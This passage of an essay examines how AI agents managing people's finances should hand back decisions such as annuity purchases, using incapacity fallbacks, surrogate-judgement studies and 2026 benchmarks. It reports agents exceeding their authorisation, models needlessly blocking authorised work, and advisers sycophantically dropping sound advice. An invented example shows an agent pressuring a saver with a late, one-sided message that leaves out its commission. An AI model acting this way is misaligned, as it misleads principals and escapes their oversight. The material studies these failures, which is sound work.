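| No reply | Ask for more time and keep trying to reach her | Carry out the fallback described in the first warning | Finds out why she is silent | Nobody goes beyond the fallback until they know the reason |
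| Refusal to engage | Let her choose a later date, if the deadline allows | Tell her once what the fallback will cost, then carry it out | Only if she agrees | Only someone she has asked to, within limits she sets |
| Temporary inability | Wait for her to recover, and set a date to check | Hold her options open | Deals with whatever can't wait | Someone with legal authority decides only the urgent part |
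| Lasting incapacity | Wait only for a proper assessment | Pay the bills and hold her options open | Takes over, if they have legal authority | They decide as she would have, or failing that in her best interests |

Suppose the 80-year-old man goes into hospital with an infection on 20 May and becomes delirious. His doctors expect him to recover within two weeks, but the offer of the sheltered flat expires on 31 May. This problem is common. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) cites studies in which a quarter to a third of adults in hospital lacked capacity when key medical decisions were due. The agent should ask the landlord to hold the flat until mid-June, even if that costs $200. If the landlord refuses, waiting is no longer the cautious choice, because the man would lose the flat. A son with legal authority could sign a tenancy that can be ended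 with a month's notice. The man would have to borrow the deposit, but he could leave the flat more easily than he could find another one.

If the woman refuses to decide, the agent's main duty is to make sure she knows what will happen as a result. It might say, "If you don't decide, your savings will stay invested and you'll lose the guaranteed rate. An annuity bought later would pay about $1,500 a year less." If she asks her sister to decide instead, the sister's authority needs a limit and an end date.

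Silence is harder to handle because the agent doesn't know which of the other cases applies. Once the trusted contact has spoken to the principal, the agent should follow the row of the table that fits her situation. Until then, it should not treat her silence as agreement with its recommendation.

Lasting incapacity may also remove the agent's authority. In English law, an ordinary power of attorney ends when the person who gave it loses capacity, but a registered lasting power of attorney can continue. How this applies to authority given to software is unsettled. The woman should therefore give a lasting power of attorney to a person while she is well, because her agent could lose its authority to pay her bills when she most needs it to. If she has named nobody, a court may have to appoint someone.

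### Fallbacks that keep the choice open

Britain is preparing a fallback for people who never choose what to do with their pension savings. The Pension Schemes Act 2026 will require trustees of workplace schemes that build up a pot of savings to offer at least one default that pays members a regular income, according to the law firm Linklaters. Trustees who can't reasonably do this for some members will have to find another scheme that will. The government thinks the change could affect about 17 million workers, who could still choose to use their savings differently (EconoTimes' *UK Consults on How Workplace Pensions Deliver Retirement Income Defaults* (2026)).

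The Act is law, but this duty, which the government calls "guided retirement", has not started. On 1 December 2026 the minister Torsten Bell told Parliament that it would begin from summer 2029 (UK Parliament's *House of Commons written question 46979* (2026)). The government is still consulting on the requirements. Another law firm, CMS, reports that the government delayed the start so that guided retirement could run alongside new collective retirement schemes. These schemes pool members' savings and pay an income that can rise or fall.

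Bell was answering an opposition MP who had asked whether savers placed in a default by trustees would have the same protection as customers of FCA-regulated firms. He said his department was exploring the pensions regulator's role and powers. An agent's fallback raises the same question of who is responsible for a result that nobody chose.

A regular income can take several forms, which differ in how much they leave open.

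| What happens if the saver never chooses | What they can still do later | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| The money stays invested and pays nothing | Anything | They go short while their savings sit unused |
| The investments pay a regular income | Buy an annuity, take cash or leave money to family | The money runs out |
| The investments pay an income until 80, then buy an annuity | Anything until 80, then very little | Silence at 80 commits them for life |
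| The savings buy an annuity at once | Very little | They die early, or the contract leaves a partner with nothing |
| The savings go into a collective scheme | Depends on the scheme's rules for leaving | The scheme cuts the income |

On 1 December the insurer L&G launched a product similar to what the second row describes. It combines a flexible income from investments with an option to buy an annuity later in life, according to Professional Pensions' *L&G launches retirement solution with embedded targeted support* (2026).

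The second row seems the best starting point for an agent's fallback. But most people never revisit a default, as the Swedish pension savers showed, so a fallback has to be tolerable even if it becomes permanent. Suppose the woman's $400,000 pays her $18,000 a year, and both the payments and the investments rise with inflation. The money would last just over 22 years, until she was 89. That is acceptable as a temporary arrangement, but she could outlive the money if it became permanent.

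Her ability to choose may also decline while the agent keeps her options open. Being able to buy an annuity at 85 is of little use if she can no longer understand it. The fallback only delays the decision, so the agent should set a new decision date within months.

Even the most reversible fallback can cause a permanent loss. If the insurer won't extend the guarantee, keeping the money invested means losing the better rate for good, which is worth $1,500 a year. Buying the annuity would secure that rate but commit $300,000 without the woman's consent. Losing the rate is the smaller mistake, unless she left instructions to the contrary.

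### Deciding as the principal would have

Sometimes a decision can't wait and the principal won't recover in time. Substituted judgement means deciding as the person would have decided if able. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates it into a factual question about what the person would have chosen in these circumstances and a moral claim that others ought to act on the answer. Under the best interests standard, the decision-maker instead chooses what would benefit the person most.

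These standards can conflict. If the man always said he would rather risk a fall than lose his garden, substituted judgement favours keeping him at home even if he would be safer in the flat. Funer and Hempeler describe a widely accepted order in which decision-makers first follow wishes the person expressed for such a situation, then infer what the person would have wanted from their values and past choices, and use best interests only if they know too little to infer this. English law calls its test best interests, but it requires decision-makers to consider the person's past and present wishes and whether the person is likely to regain capacity.

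Relatives are only moderately good at substituted judgement. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies that asked people which treatments they would want in hypothetical illnesses and asked their surrogates to predict the answers. Across 2,595 pairs of people and 19,526 paired answers, surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate, nor were those who had already discussed the patient's wishes.

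Frey, Hertwig and Herzog (2014), in *Surrogate Decision Making*, compared ways of choosing a surrogate. They asked 618 people online and 50 recruited in retirement homes to rank six methods. Separately, in 64 Swiss families, one member answered questions about 24 medical scenarios and the others predicted the answers.

| Who decides | Place in the online ranking | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
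| Someone the patient chose | First | 68% |
| The family, after a discussion | Second | 71% |
| The family, by majority vote | Third | 72% |
| The relative whom the law specifies | In the bottom half | 70% |
| The doctor | In the bottom half | Not tested |
| A statistical rule based on similar patients | Last | Not tested |

People liked some methods more than others, but the methods were almost equally accurate. Even a family member picked at random would have been right 67% of the time. Accuracy varied more by scenario. It was 85% where most people wanted treatment and 60% where opinion was divided, and a family most needs to know the particular person's wishes in the divided cases.

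Families also tended to assume that the patient wanted treatment. The researchers counted tied votes as no treatment. Counting them as treatment would have cut the accuracy of voting to 64%, so the tie-breaking rule affected accuracy more than the choice of surrogate did.

All these choices were hypothetical, and relatives may be better or worse at predicting decisions about money. Still, the woman has little reason to choose a decision-maker based on how well they can predict her wishes. She would do better to choose someone she trusts, who will not profit from the result and whose decision her family will accept. If her daughter stands to inherit, she could require that her daughter and a friend agree on the decision.

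The agent will probably brief whoever decides in the principal's place, and it may tell them what they want to hear. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) tested whether AI advisers abandoned appropriate medical advice when a user preferred a worse option. One comparison was between patients and caregivers seeking advice for a parent. The user's preference increased switching by 1.3 percentage points less for caregivers than for patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So a relative's preference may sway an agent about as much as the principal's own. The agent should write its briefing before it learns what the relative wants.

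### Can software predict the choice?

In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a Patient Preference Predictor. Researchers would survey many people about their circumstances, their values and the treatments they would want in various illnesses. A statistical model would then estimate what a patient with similar characteristics would choose. According to Funer and Hempeler, Rid and Wendler considered three uses. The estimate could inform a discussion, serve as a "weak default" that stands unless the surrogate objects, or serve as a "strong default" that gives way only to compelling reasons to think it contradicts the patient's values.

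*Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of 1,169 people in which 78.9% wanted a patient preference predictor to play a part if a car accident left them unable to decide. Frey's participants ranked a statistical rule last, but that rule made the decision itself. People may welcome a prediction as evidence and still want a human to decide.

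Critics objected that decisions about a patient should not be based on the patient's age, religion and education. In reply, Earp and others proposed a personalised predictor, a language model trained on the patient's own emails, posts and medical records.

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that the personalised version fails whether or not the records contain the patient's views on the matter. If they do, people can read those views directly, and training a model on them would strip out when the patient said something, to whom, and whether it was a joke. If they don't, the model will fill the gap with patterns from the general population and may present its guess in the patient's own style. Marchegiani would use AI to find relevant statements and show them word for word, with their date, source and context, leaving relatives and doctors to weigh them.

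Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) had defended the proposal against earlier critics a month before, in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. They accept that language models can change their answers when someone rewords a question, but point out that people do this too. They also accept that nobody can check a program's prediction of what an incapacitated patient would have chosen, but nobody can check a relative's guess either. They propose asking people who can still make decisions what they would choose in hypothetical cases, then comparing how well relatives and software predict the answers.

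Marchegiani's dilemma is strongest when the records contain either a clear statement or nothing useful, but much evidence lies in between. Two hundred small spending decisions might show that a person is cautious even if none mentions annuities, and a relative who read all two hundred might not see the pattern. Experiments can settle whether a model combines weak clues better than a relative does. Whatever the experiments show, relatives should see the original statements when a decision is irreversible, because they may recognise a joke or remember the argument that prompted a remark.

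*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke et al., 2025) reported the first accuracy test of a machine-learning predictor of patient preferences. It used survey answers from 1,811 Swiss people to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. The models were right up to 70.6% of the time and did better than the person's partner. But the test covered a single yes-or-no question, and if, say, 65% of people wanted resuscitation, always predicting "yes" would be right 65% of the time.

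Language models have scored similarly or higher in easier tests. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 50 simulated cancer patients. After seeing 28 of a patient's treatment choices, it correctly predicted about 70% of the rest. In a later study of kidney transplants, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, it correctly predicted 75.5% of choices after seeing one of a patient's earlier choices and 80.0% after seeing five. Newer models may do better. However, the researchers generated both sets of patients from statistical patterns in real answers, and real people are probably less regular.

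Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, had 15 people train an AI proxy to make resuscitation decisions for them. The participants and the proxy agreed 86.7% of the time across five scenarios. However, participants had told the proxy their preferences in the same session, so it did not have to infer them from old messages.

These results justify using a prediction as one piece of evidence, but not making an irreversible decision on it alone, since a predictor that is right 70% of the time is wrong for three people in ten. According to *Patient preference predictors revisited*, no clinic has adopted one in the 18 years since researchers suggested the idea. Accuracy may not be enough. *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots* (Starke and Jox, 2024) argued that a digital twin of a patient would not respect the patient's autonomy, though Starke and Jox later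 helped to build the Swiss predictor.

### When the agent has shaped the evidence

People who debate predictors mostly assume that the patient's records show what the patient wanted. After twelve years of delegation, many of the woman's records reflect her agent's judgment about what she should do, because it chose the funds, drafted the messages and framed the questions she answered.

Suppose the records contain 1,000 financial decisions, and in 950 of them she approved the agent's recommendation. A predictor that always predicted she would follow the agent would be right 95% of the time without using any information about her. If the agent used this predictor to decide about the annuity, it would be treating its own recommendation as her wish. The other 50 decisions are a better test of a predictor, but they may be too few and too old to be reliable.

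Showing relatives the woman's original statements helps less here than it would for an ordinary patient, because she may have written "yes, safety first" just after one of the agent's lopsided briefings. The relatives would need to see that briefing too.

When the agent records a decision, it should note who initiated it and what the principal had seen beforehand. The most useful evidence would come from before she delegated, from times she overruled the agent, from decisions she kept for herself, and from yearly reviews in which she stated her aims first. An independent system should make any prediction from these records, and it should be able to report that the evidence is insufficient. If it relied mainly on her approvals of the agent's recommendations, two systems could agree while both repeating the agent's old advice.

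### Instructions written in advance

The woman could avoid much of this guesswork by writing instructions while she can still decide. Funer and Hempeler give two reasons to prefer instructions to predictions. Instructions are direct evidence of what she wanted, and writing them is an act of choice, whereas even an accurate prediction involves no decision by her.

She might write: "If I can't decide by the deadline, keep my savings invested and pay me $1,500 a month. My sister Ruth decides anything that can't wait. Don't buy anything permanent unless Ruth and an independent adviser both agree. I care more about not running out of money than about leaving any. Ask me again by June 2040."

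Such a note settles who decides, what happens in the meantime and which acts need more than one person's approval, but it cannot cover every choice. Medical instructions are often too general for the case at hand, and many people never write any. Frey and colleagues cite a study of 16,678 Americans who had died, only 10% of whom had written instructions. An agent can prompt its principal to write them, but its fallback also has to work for someone who never did.

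Instructions can also go out of date. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) found that more than 70% of preferences were stable in 17 of the 24 studies with usable figures. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 later studies with 5,711 patients and found less stability. In ten of those studies, at least half of the patients changed their goals or preferences.

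The reviews disagree partly because they counted differently. Murali and colleagues counted anyone who changed their mind at least once, and studies that asked more often found more change. In the better studies, each extra round of questions was associated with about seven percentage points more patients changing their minds. Some of that may be noise. If people with settled views have a 10% chance of giving a stray answer each time, 10% of them will appear to change after one follow-up question, and 34% after four. But Murali and colleagues also linked changes to patients' health, mood and understanding of their prognosis, and planning ahead did not reliably prevent them.

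*The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, a study of frail older people, found that at least 80% consistently gave the same importance to broad aims such as staying independent or comfortable, but only 61% did so for extending life, the aim most likely to conflict with the others. Murali and colleagues found no difference in stability between overall goals and specific preferences. A written statement such as "I value security" is therefore no more protection against a change of mind than a specific choice, and it leaves more for others to interpret.

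It makes sense to date each instruction, record the reason for it, and revisit it at the yearly review and after a bereavement, a serious diagnosis or a large change in wealth. Rehearsing specific cases may also help the principal discover what she wants. Some participants in Sim's study thought an AI proxy could help with this by simulating scenarios and prompting reflection.

While the woman has capacity, her present decision overrides anything she wrote before. The agent can point out the conflict, ask whether she has changed her mind, and delay an irreversible payment for a period she agreed to in advance, but it should not use her instructions from 2038 to veto what she wants in 2039.

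The harder case is someone who has lost capacity but still has wishes. Suppose the man wrote at 78 that he never wanted to leave his house. At 84 he has dementia, is lonely and frightened there, and brightens whenever he visits the sheltered flats. One view is that he made a considered choice about how his life should end, and his illness should not entitle others to undo it. The other is that he will live with the decision as he is now, and at 78 he could not have known what this would be like.

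Each view seems right for some decisions. His present wishes should count for most when they concern his daily comfort, he expresses them consistently, and the old instruction did not foresee his situation. All three apply to the flat, so his son should arrange a month's trial stay for him there and keep the house. The old instruction should count for more if the man suddenly wants to give the house to someone he met last week, because he may have written it to protect himself from exactly that.

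## Worked example: a retirement income decision after twelve years of delegation

Kevin is an invented saver. He is 66, lives in England with his wife Julie, who is 63, and has a £240,000 pension pot that an AI agent has managed for twelve years. He stops work at the end of December 2026 and wants £16,800 a year from the pot on top of his State Pension. No such agent existed in 2014, but the case is set in 2026 so that it can use real annuity rates and tax rules.

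He can buy a lifetime annuity, choose drawdown (leaving the money invested and withdrawing some each year), or do some of each.

### What an annuity would pay

Hargreaves Lansdown's *The best annuity rates from the UK's leading annuity providers* (2026) lists the best quotes on 19 November. For £100,000, a 65-year-old could get a level income of £8,167 a year that stopped at death. A joint-life annuity, which keeps paying half to a surviving partner three years younger, started at £7,586 a year. At those rates, Kevin's whole pot would buy £19,601 a year for himself alone, or £18,206 with half continuing to Julie. At 66 he would get slightly more.

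Neither income rises with prices. An annuity rising by 3% a year started at £6,062, compared with £8,103 for a level one with the same five-year guarantee. The rising annuity would pay more than the level one each year from the eleventh year, but Kevin would be 85 before it had paid him more in total.

The choice of insurer matters too. *Best annuity rates November 2026* (Davies, 2026) lists quotes from six insurers for a healthy 65-year-old with £100,000, ranging from £6,703 to £8,151 a year. On Kevin's pot the gap would be £3,475 a year, although five of the six quotes were within £291 of each other. Poor health raises the income because the insurer expects to pay for fewer years. In June 2025 an overweight smoker with high blood pressure and high cholesterol could get 6% to 15% more than the standard rate. Kevin's agent therefore needs to ask about his health again, though he turns out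 to be well.

### Tax

People can usually take a quarter of a pension pot as a tax-free lump sum, according to the government's guide *Tax when you get a pension*. For Kevin, that would be £60,000. He pays income tax on the rest as he receives it, once his total income passes £12,570 a year. His State Pension alone will exceed that from April 2027, when it rises to £13,036, so he will pay 20% on every taxable pound from the pot. The October Budget created a new allowance for pensioners with little other income, but Kevin won't get it because it disappears above £13,316, according to Davies in *State pension recipients with the lowest incomes given new tax-free allowance*. If he put the whole pot into an annuity, he would pay tax on every payment and forgo the tax-free lump sum.

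From 6 April 2027, most unused pension money will count towards a person's estate for inheritance tax, according to HMRC, the tax authority. Years ago, Kevin's agent assumed that he should spend his other savings first and leave his pension to his children. The tax advantage of that plan will then shrink, and the agent never asked whether he wanted to leave them the pension at all.

### How long drawdown would last

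Let *W* be the pot, *c* the amount Kevin withdraws at the start of each year, and *g* the yearly growth. After one year he has (*W* − *c*)(1 + *g*). Repeating this for *n* years and setting the balance to zero gives

*n* = −ln(1 − *Wg* / (*c*(1 + *g*))) / ln(1 + *g*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. With 3% growth, *Wg* is £7,200 and *c*(1 + *g*) is £17,304. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.416, so *n* is −ln(0.584) / ln(1.03), or 18.2 years. Kevin could make 18 full withdrawals, and at 84 he would find about £3,400 left. The formula works only if he withdraws enough to run the pot down. If he took less than about £6,990 a year, 3% growth would replace all of it and the money would never run out.

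| Growth each year | How long £240,000 lasts at £16,800 a year | Kevin's age when it runs out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3 years | 80 |
| 1% | 15.3 years | 81 |
| 2% | 16.6 years | 82 |
| 3% | 18.2 years | 84 |
| 5% | 23.4 years | 89 |

Britain's statistics office, the ONS, projects that men who were 65 in 2024 will live another 20.0 years on average, and women another 22.7. At 3% growth, an average man would outlive the pot by about a year. Julie would be only 81 when it ran out. One man in four lives to 92, according to an ONS estimate reported by The London Weekly, and the pot would have to grow by about 5.6% every year to last that long.

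Steady growth is also a generous assumption. If the investments fell 20% in the first year and then grew by 3% a year, the money would last only thirteen and a half years. To see how long it would last if his withdrawals rose with prices, Kevin should set *g* to growth above inflation.

Drawdown can't safely match the annuity's income. If Kevin withdrew £19,601 a year, the pot would last about 15 years at 3% growth. An insurer can pay that much for life because customers who die early leave money in the pool for those who live long.

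The agent also works out a mix. Kevin would take the £60,000 tax-free, spend £150,000 on a joint-life annuity paying £11,379 a year, and leave £30,000 invested. He would draw another £5,421 a year from the £90,000 outside the annuity, which would run out after 22 years. The table assumes 3% growth throughout and leaves out tax and the State Pension.

| Option | Income at 66 | Income at 90 | What Julie has if Kevin dies at 75 |
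|---|---|---|---|
| Single-life annuity | £19,601 | £19,601 | Nothing |
| Joint-life annuity | £18,206 | £18,206 | £9,103 a year |
| Drawdown | £16,800 | Nothing | About £137,000 |
| Mix | £16,800 | £11,379 | £5,690 a year and about £61,000 |

The joint-life annuity pays more than the mix at both ages, but with the mix Kevin could still withdraw £90,000 for a new roof or a care bill. After tax, the difference in income is small at first. In a full tax year he would keep £14,565 from the joint-life annuity and £14,524 from the mix, as long as he spent the tax-free cash first, which would last at least eleven years.

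### Why "do you agree?" reveals so little

Kevin could follow every figure above and still have little idea what a lifelong income is worth to him. In *Cognitive Constraints on Valuing Annuities*, Brown, Kapteyn and colleagues (2015) asked 2,112 American adults what lump sum they would accept to give up $100 a month of their state pension for life, and what they would pay for an extra $100 a month. The payments rose with prices, and their median value, based on interest rates and life expectancy, was $16,855. The median selling price was $13,750, but the median buying price was only $3,000.

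Individuals were inconsistent too. The median person's buying and selling prices differed by a factor of ten. People who demanded more than average to sell also tended to offer less than average to buy, so their prices did not simply reflect how much they valued annuities. Brown and colleagues think that people who can't judge an annuity protect themselves by refusing to trade unless the price is very attractive. Some refused even very attractive prices. More than 6% would not give up $100 a month for less than $200,000, although 0.6% annual interest on that sum would replace the payments.

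A shortage of cash doesn't explain the gap between buying and selling prices, since for 91% of people it was not the reason for their low buying price. Attachment to what they already had doesn't explain it either, because the gap was about as large when both options changed their finances. The gap was wider among people aged 65 or over and among those who knew less about finance. The choices were hypothetical and people made them without advice, so real buyers may do better. Still, carelessness alone seems unlikely to explain why the people who asked the most when selling also offered the least when buying.

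Suppose the agent asks Kevin whether he agrees to exchange £240,000 for £18,206 a year for life, and he says no. He may want to keep the money, or he may distrust any exchange he can't judge. To help tell which, the agent can also ask whether he would give up the £18,206 a year for £240,000 if he already had it. If he prefers the money, he should say no to the first question and yes to the second. If he says no to both, he probably needs more help before the agent treats either answer as a preference. A single yes is no easier to interpret, because the agent may have got it by describing the annuity as if Kevin already owned it. Nobody has tested this pair of questions as a check on consent.

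*Behavioral Impediments to Valuing Annuities*, by Brown, Kapteyn and colleagues, reports a later survey of about 4,000 American adults. People valued annuities less consistently when the choice was more complex, and more consistently when the researchers prompted them to think about it together with how fast they would spend their savings. This suggests that considering the two together could help Kevin, so his agent shows him the drawdown table beside the annuity quotes.

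### The handover

The agent plans backwards from 4 December, the last day it can arrange payments for January, and leaves extra time at each stage in case Kevin is slow.

| Date in 2026 | What happens |
|---|---|
| 8 June | The agent tells Kevin what he must decide, by when, and what it will do if he doesn't |
| 22 June | Kevin answers a follow-up call and agrees to a meeting |
| 6 July | They go through the agent's past choices, and he updates his health details |
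| 14 September | He and Julie work out what they spend |
| 6 October | He has a free appointment with Pension Wise |
| 29 October | The agent revises its tax figures after the Budget |
| 19 November | Briefing, teach-back and a provisional choice |
| 23 November | An independent adviser questions him |
| 30 November | He confirms his choice or changes it |
| 4 December | If he has made no valid choice, the agent leaves the pot invested and arranges £1,400 a month from January |

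Insurers hold their quotes for only a limited time, so on 19 November the agent also checks that the ones it is showing him will still be valid on 30 November. Then it gives him this briefing:

> You have until 4 December to decide how your £240,000 pension will pay you. You last studied it in 2014. I have chosen the investments since then, and in 2017 I merged in your 1991 pension, which ended a guarantee worth £440 a year. I also assumed, without asking you, that you wanted to leave the pension to your children. An annuity for you alone would pay £19,601 a year and stop when you die. One that pays Julie half after your death would start at £18,206. Neither rises with prices, and you can't cancel either one after 30 days. If you instead withdraw £16,800 a year, the money might last until you are 84, or 80 if it doesn't grow. You can also combine an annuity with withdrawals. Nobody knows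 how long you will live or what markets will do. My company earns £900 if you buy an annuity through me and nothing if you don't.

Losing the guarantee is a realistic risk. Davies advises anyone who started a pension in the 1980s or 1990s to ask whether it includes a guaranteed annuity rate, since these rates are much more generous than today's. Kevin's old pension held £24,000 and promised 10% a year, or £2,400, whereas the same sum would now buy about £1,960 a year. The commission is also realistic, as the consumer group that published Davies's table discloses that it earns one when readers buy an annuity through its partner.

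The agent asks Kevin how he would explain the choice to Julie. "I'd take the one that pays £19,600," he says. "It's guaranteed, so if I go first you'd carry on getting it." This is a serious mistake. His father's works pension kept paying his mother after his father died, and Kevin assumed every pension did the same.

"I should have made that clearer," the agent replies. "'Guaranteed' means the insurer pays you for as long as you live. If you died in March, Julie would get nothing more from it. For her to get £9,103 a year, you'd need the other annuity, and your own income would start £1,395 lower." It then asks what Julie would have under each option if he died at 75. "Nothing from the first," Kevin says, "about nine thousand a year from the second, and whatever's left if I keep it invested." When the agent asks for the worst that could happen with drawdown, he says it would be living to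 90.

Kevin tells the agent that Julie's security matters more to him than leaving money to the children, who both own their homes. He provisionally chooses to put everything into the joint-life annuity. The agent then reverses the question and asks whether he would swap the income back for £240,000. He says no, which is consistent with his first answer.

Only now does the agent recommend the mix, on the assumption that he wants some cash for emergencies. It tells him that the mix would pay £6,827 a year less than the joint-life annuity at 90. Kevin takes the figures to an adviser who charges a fixed £600 and hasn't seen the agent's recommendation. Speaking to Kevin alone, the adviser asks how he would manage if prices doubled. Kevin says that Julie's State Pension will start in a few years, and that they could draw more from the £90,000. On 30 November he chooses the mix, and the agent records:

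> Kevin takes £60,000 tax-free, buys a £150,000 joint-life annuity paying £11,379 a year, and leaves £30,000 invested. On 19 November he thought a single-life annuity would keep paying Julie after he died. I corrected this, and on 23 November he explained it correctly to the adviser. He chose the joint-life annuity for the whole pot before hearing my recommendation, then changed his mind. He explained, "I want Julie safe, and some cash in case the roof goes." He does not want the pension kept for the children. I may buy only this contract, by 4 December. I will remind him on 21 December that he can still cancel.

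The agent stores the contract, the quotes, the briefing and the adviser's notes with this record.

### The same decision, handled badly

Now suppose the agent has the same quotes but says nothing until the evening of 3 December.

| What the agent does | Where it fails |
|---|---|
| Sends its first message at 10.40 p.m. on 3 December | Kevin has no time to get advice or talk to Julie properly |
| Writes, "Good news! I've found you a guaranteed £19,601 a year for life. The offer ends tomorrow. Do you agree?" | It offers one option and leaves out Julie, the tax-free cash, the lost guarantee and its company's £900 |
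| Reuses his health details from 2014 | If he had become ill since, he would miss a higher income |
| Accepts "Fine, go ahead" as his decision | It has no idea whether he knows that the payments stop when he dies |
| Buys the annuity four minutes later | He has no chance to reconsider before the purchase |
| Files the insurer's cancellation notice without mentioning it | He misses the last date on which he could undo the purchase |
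| Records "Approved, 22.44" | A later reviewer can't tell what he understood |

Everything in the message is true, and the deadline is real, though it is tight only because the agent waited. As in the good version, Kevin believes Julie will keep the income after he dies. But if he dies after four years, he will have received £78,404 for his £240,000, and Julie will get nothing more.

Even at 10.40 p.m. the agent could have avoided this by asking what Julie would receive if he died first. His answer would have exposed the mistake. The agent could then have left the pot invested, paid him £1,400 a month from January and started the handover properly in the new year.

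## Testing whether handovers work

In the bad version of Kevin's handover, the agent asked for permission before it bought the annuity. It would have passed a test that checked only whether agents ask first. Researchers published several such tests in 2026, and they are useful because an agent that never asks can't hand a decision back. But a full test also has to measure what people decide after the agent asks.

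### Judging a case and acting on it

*DelegationBench*, from October 2026, has 156 short scenarios, each with a user's instruction, some context and one action an agent might take. A model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. The scenarios include 48 matched pairs, each meant to differ in only one feature: whether the user requested the action, how serious a mistake would be, whether the action is reversible, or whether other people will see the result. In one pair, a user wants generated files cleared from a folder. The agent would move a picture to the trash in one scenario and permanently delete it in the other.

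Three computer science students labelled every scenario. Models are usually scored by how often they agree with the majority label, which can be misleading, as a crude keyword rule showed. The rule asks for information if a scenario contains certain phrases, asks for permission if it contains one of 14 risk words, and otherwise acts. It agreed with the students on 69.1% of scenarios, more often than eight of the ten models tested. But its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs, while the models responded as intended in 46% to 71% of them. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed with the students most often, but it was just as likely to act when the stakes were higher as when they were lower. A test of the woman's agent should therefore also use pairs, such as the same fund switch with and without an exit charge.

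The models also had to carry out 48 of the scenarios as tasks, using simulated tools. Every model asked less often when acting than when judging a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate of asking fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The cause of the drop is unclear because the two tests differed in several ways, including that the acting models didn't see the proposed action and nobody mentioned permission. But a model's answers about hypothetical cases are evidently a poor guide to how often it will check with its user.

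When an agent did ask, the researchers replied "yes, go ahead", which settled 97.5% of simple requests for permission. But nearly half of the questions offered alternatives, asked about timing, or combined a request for permission with a request for information, and a plain yes settled far fewer of those. If the woman's agent asks whether to buy the annuity now or wait until spring, it shouldn't treat "yes" as an instruction to buy.

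*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents exceed their instructions, using four models and 286 tasks based on 44 real cases of this. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, and more reasoning made no overall difference. Agents consulted the user before finishing in 31.8% of runs, and overstepped in 14.0% of those, compared with 21.6% of the rest. This difference remained after adjusting for the model, the software around it and the type of task, but asking may not have caused it, because the agents chose when to ask.

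In matched tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than under malicious instructions (17.6%). This matters for a twelve-year mandate because an agent will face ordinary pressures far more often than attacks.

### Noticing what is missing

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested whether agents notice that they lack information. They took 300 software and database tasks and removed, made vague or contradicted three to five essential details in each. One task was to count "quick" pit stops, with no definition of "quick". Agents could ask a simulated human questions, and they had to resolve every gap to solve a task.

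In April 2026, leading models solved 75% to 89% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts when they had all the information. When they had to decide for themselves whether to ask, they solved 4% to 24%. The results for database tasks show that models failed in different ways:

| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that addressed a gap |
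|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

The last two columns are recall and precision. Trinh and colleagues combine them into a score called Ask-F1:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent can't get a high score by asking about everything. If it finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions, its recall is 80% but its precision is 8%, which gives an Ask-F1 of 14.5%.

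Agents found most gaps only by working on the task. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had the written request alone. The woman's agent might likewise not discover that it needs her medical history until it fills in an insurer's form. Completing a draft application in January would help bring up such questions before September.

Training can improve this behaviour. Trinh and colleagues gave a smaller model a reward of 0.3 for each question that addressed a gap, subtracted 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and added a final reward for the share of gaps it had found. On new tasks, the model asked better questions and succeeded more often. Training on database tasks also improved performance on software tasks, and vice versa.

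Newer models have closed much of the gap. Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* ranking lists Meta's Muse Wonder at 79.7%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.3% and GPT-6 Astra at 65.3%. These scores are unlabeled but are presumably the same solution rate. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 24% overall in the April paper but 38% in the ranking, so a change in the test may explain some of the rise.

### Too much caution

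Agents can also ask unnecessarily. In *SteerBench-Work*, Serdar and Mertayak (2026) described 106 workplace decisions to models in 30 configurations and asked whether an agent should go ahead. The models wrongly held back authorised work 28.1% of the time and wrongly allowed unsafe work 1.0% of the time. In one scenario, an agent was about to send 12,400 debt notices that a legal check had found unlawful, and all 30 configurations stopped it. In the matching scenario, an agent had one notice to send and signed confirmation that it was lawful, but only six configurations let it go ahead.

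Some of these labels are debatable. When Serdar and Mertayak used the majority view of three other raters instead of their own, the rate of needless holding rose to 41.1%. The models in the study date from before 8 June 2026, and newer ones may be less cautious.

Models were very cautious in Serdar and Mertayak's study, but agents overstepped in a fifth of Zhang and colleagues' runs. The two studies used different models, scenarios and tasks. Serdar and Mertayak asked models to judge a described action, and *DelegationBench* found that models were more likely to ask in that setting. An agent could therefore seem too cautious in a written test and still overstep when doing the work. Excess caution also matters in a handover, because needless questions add to approval fatigue.

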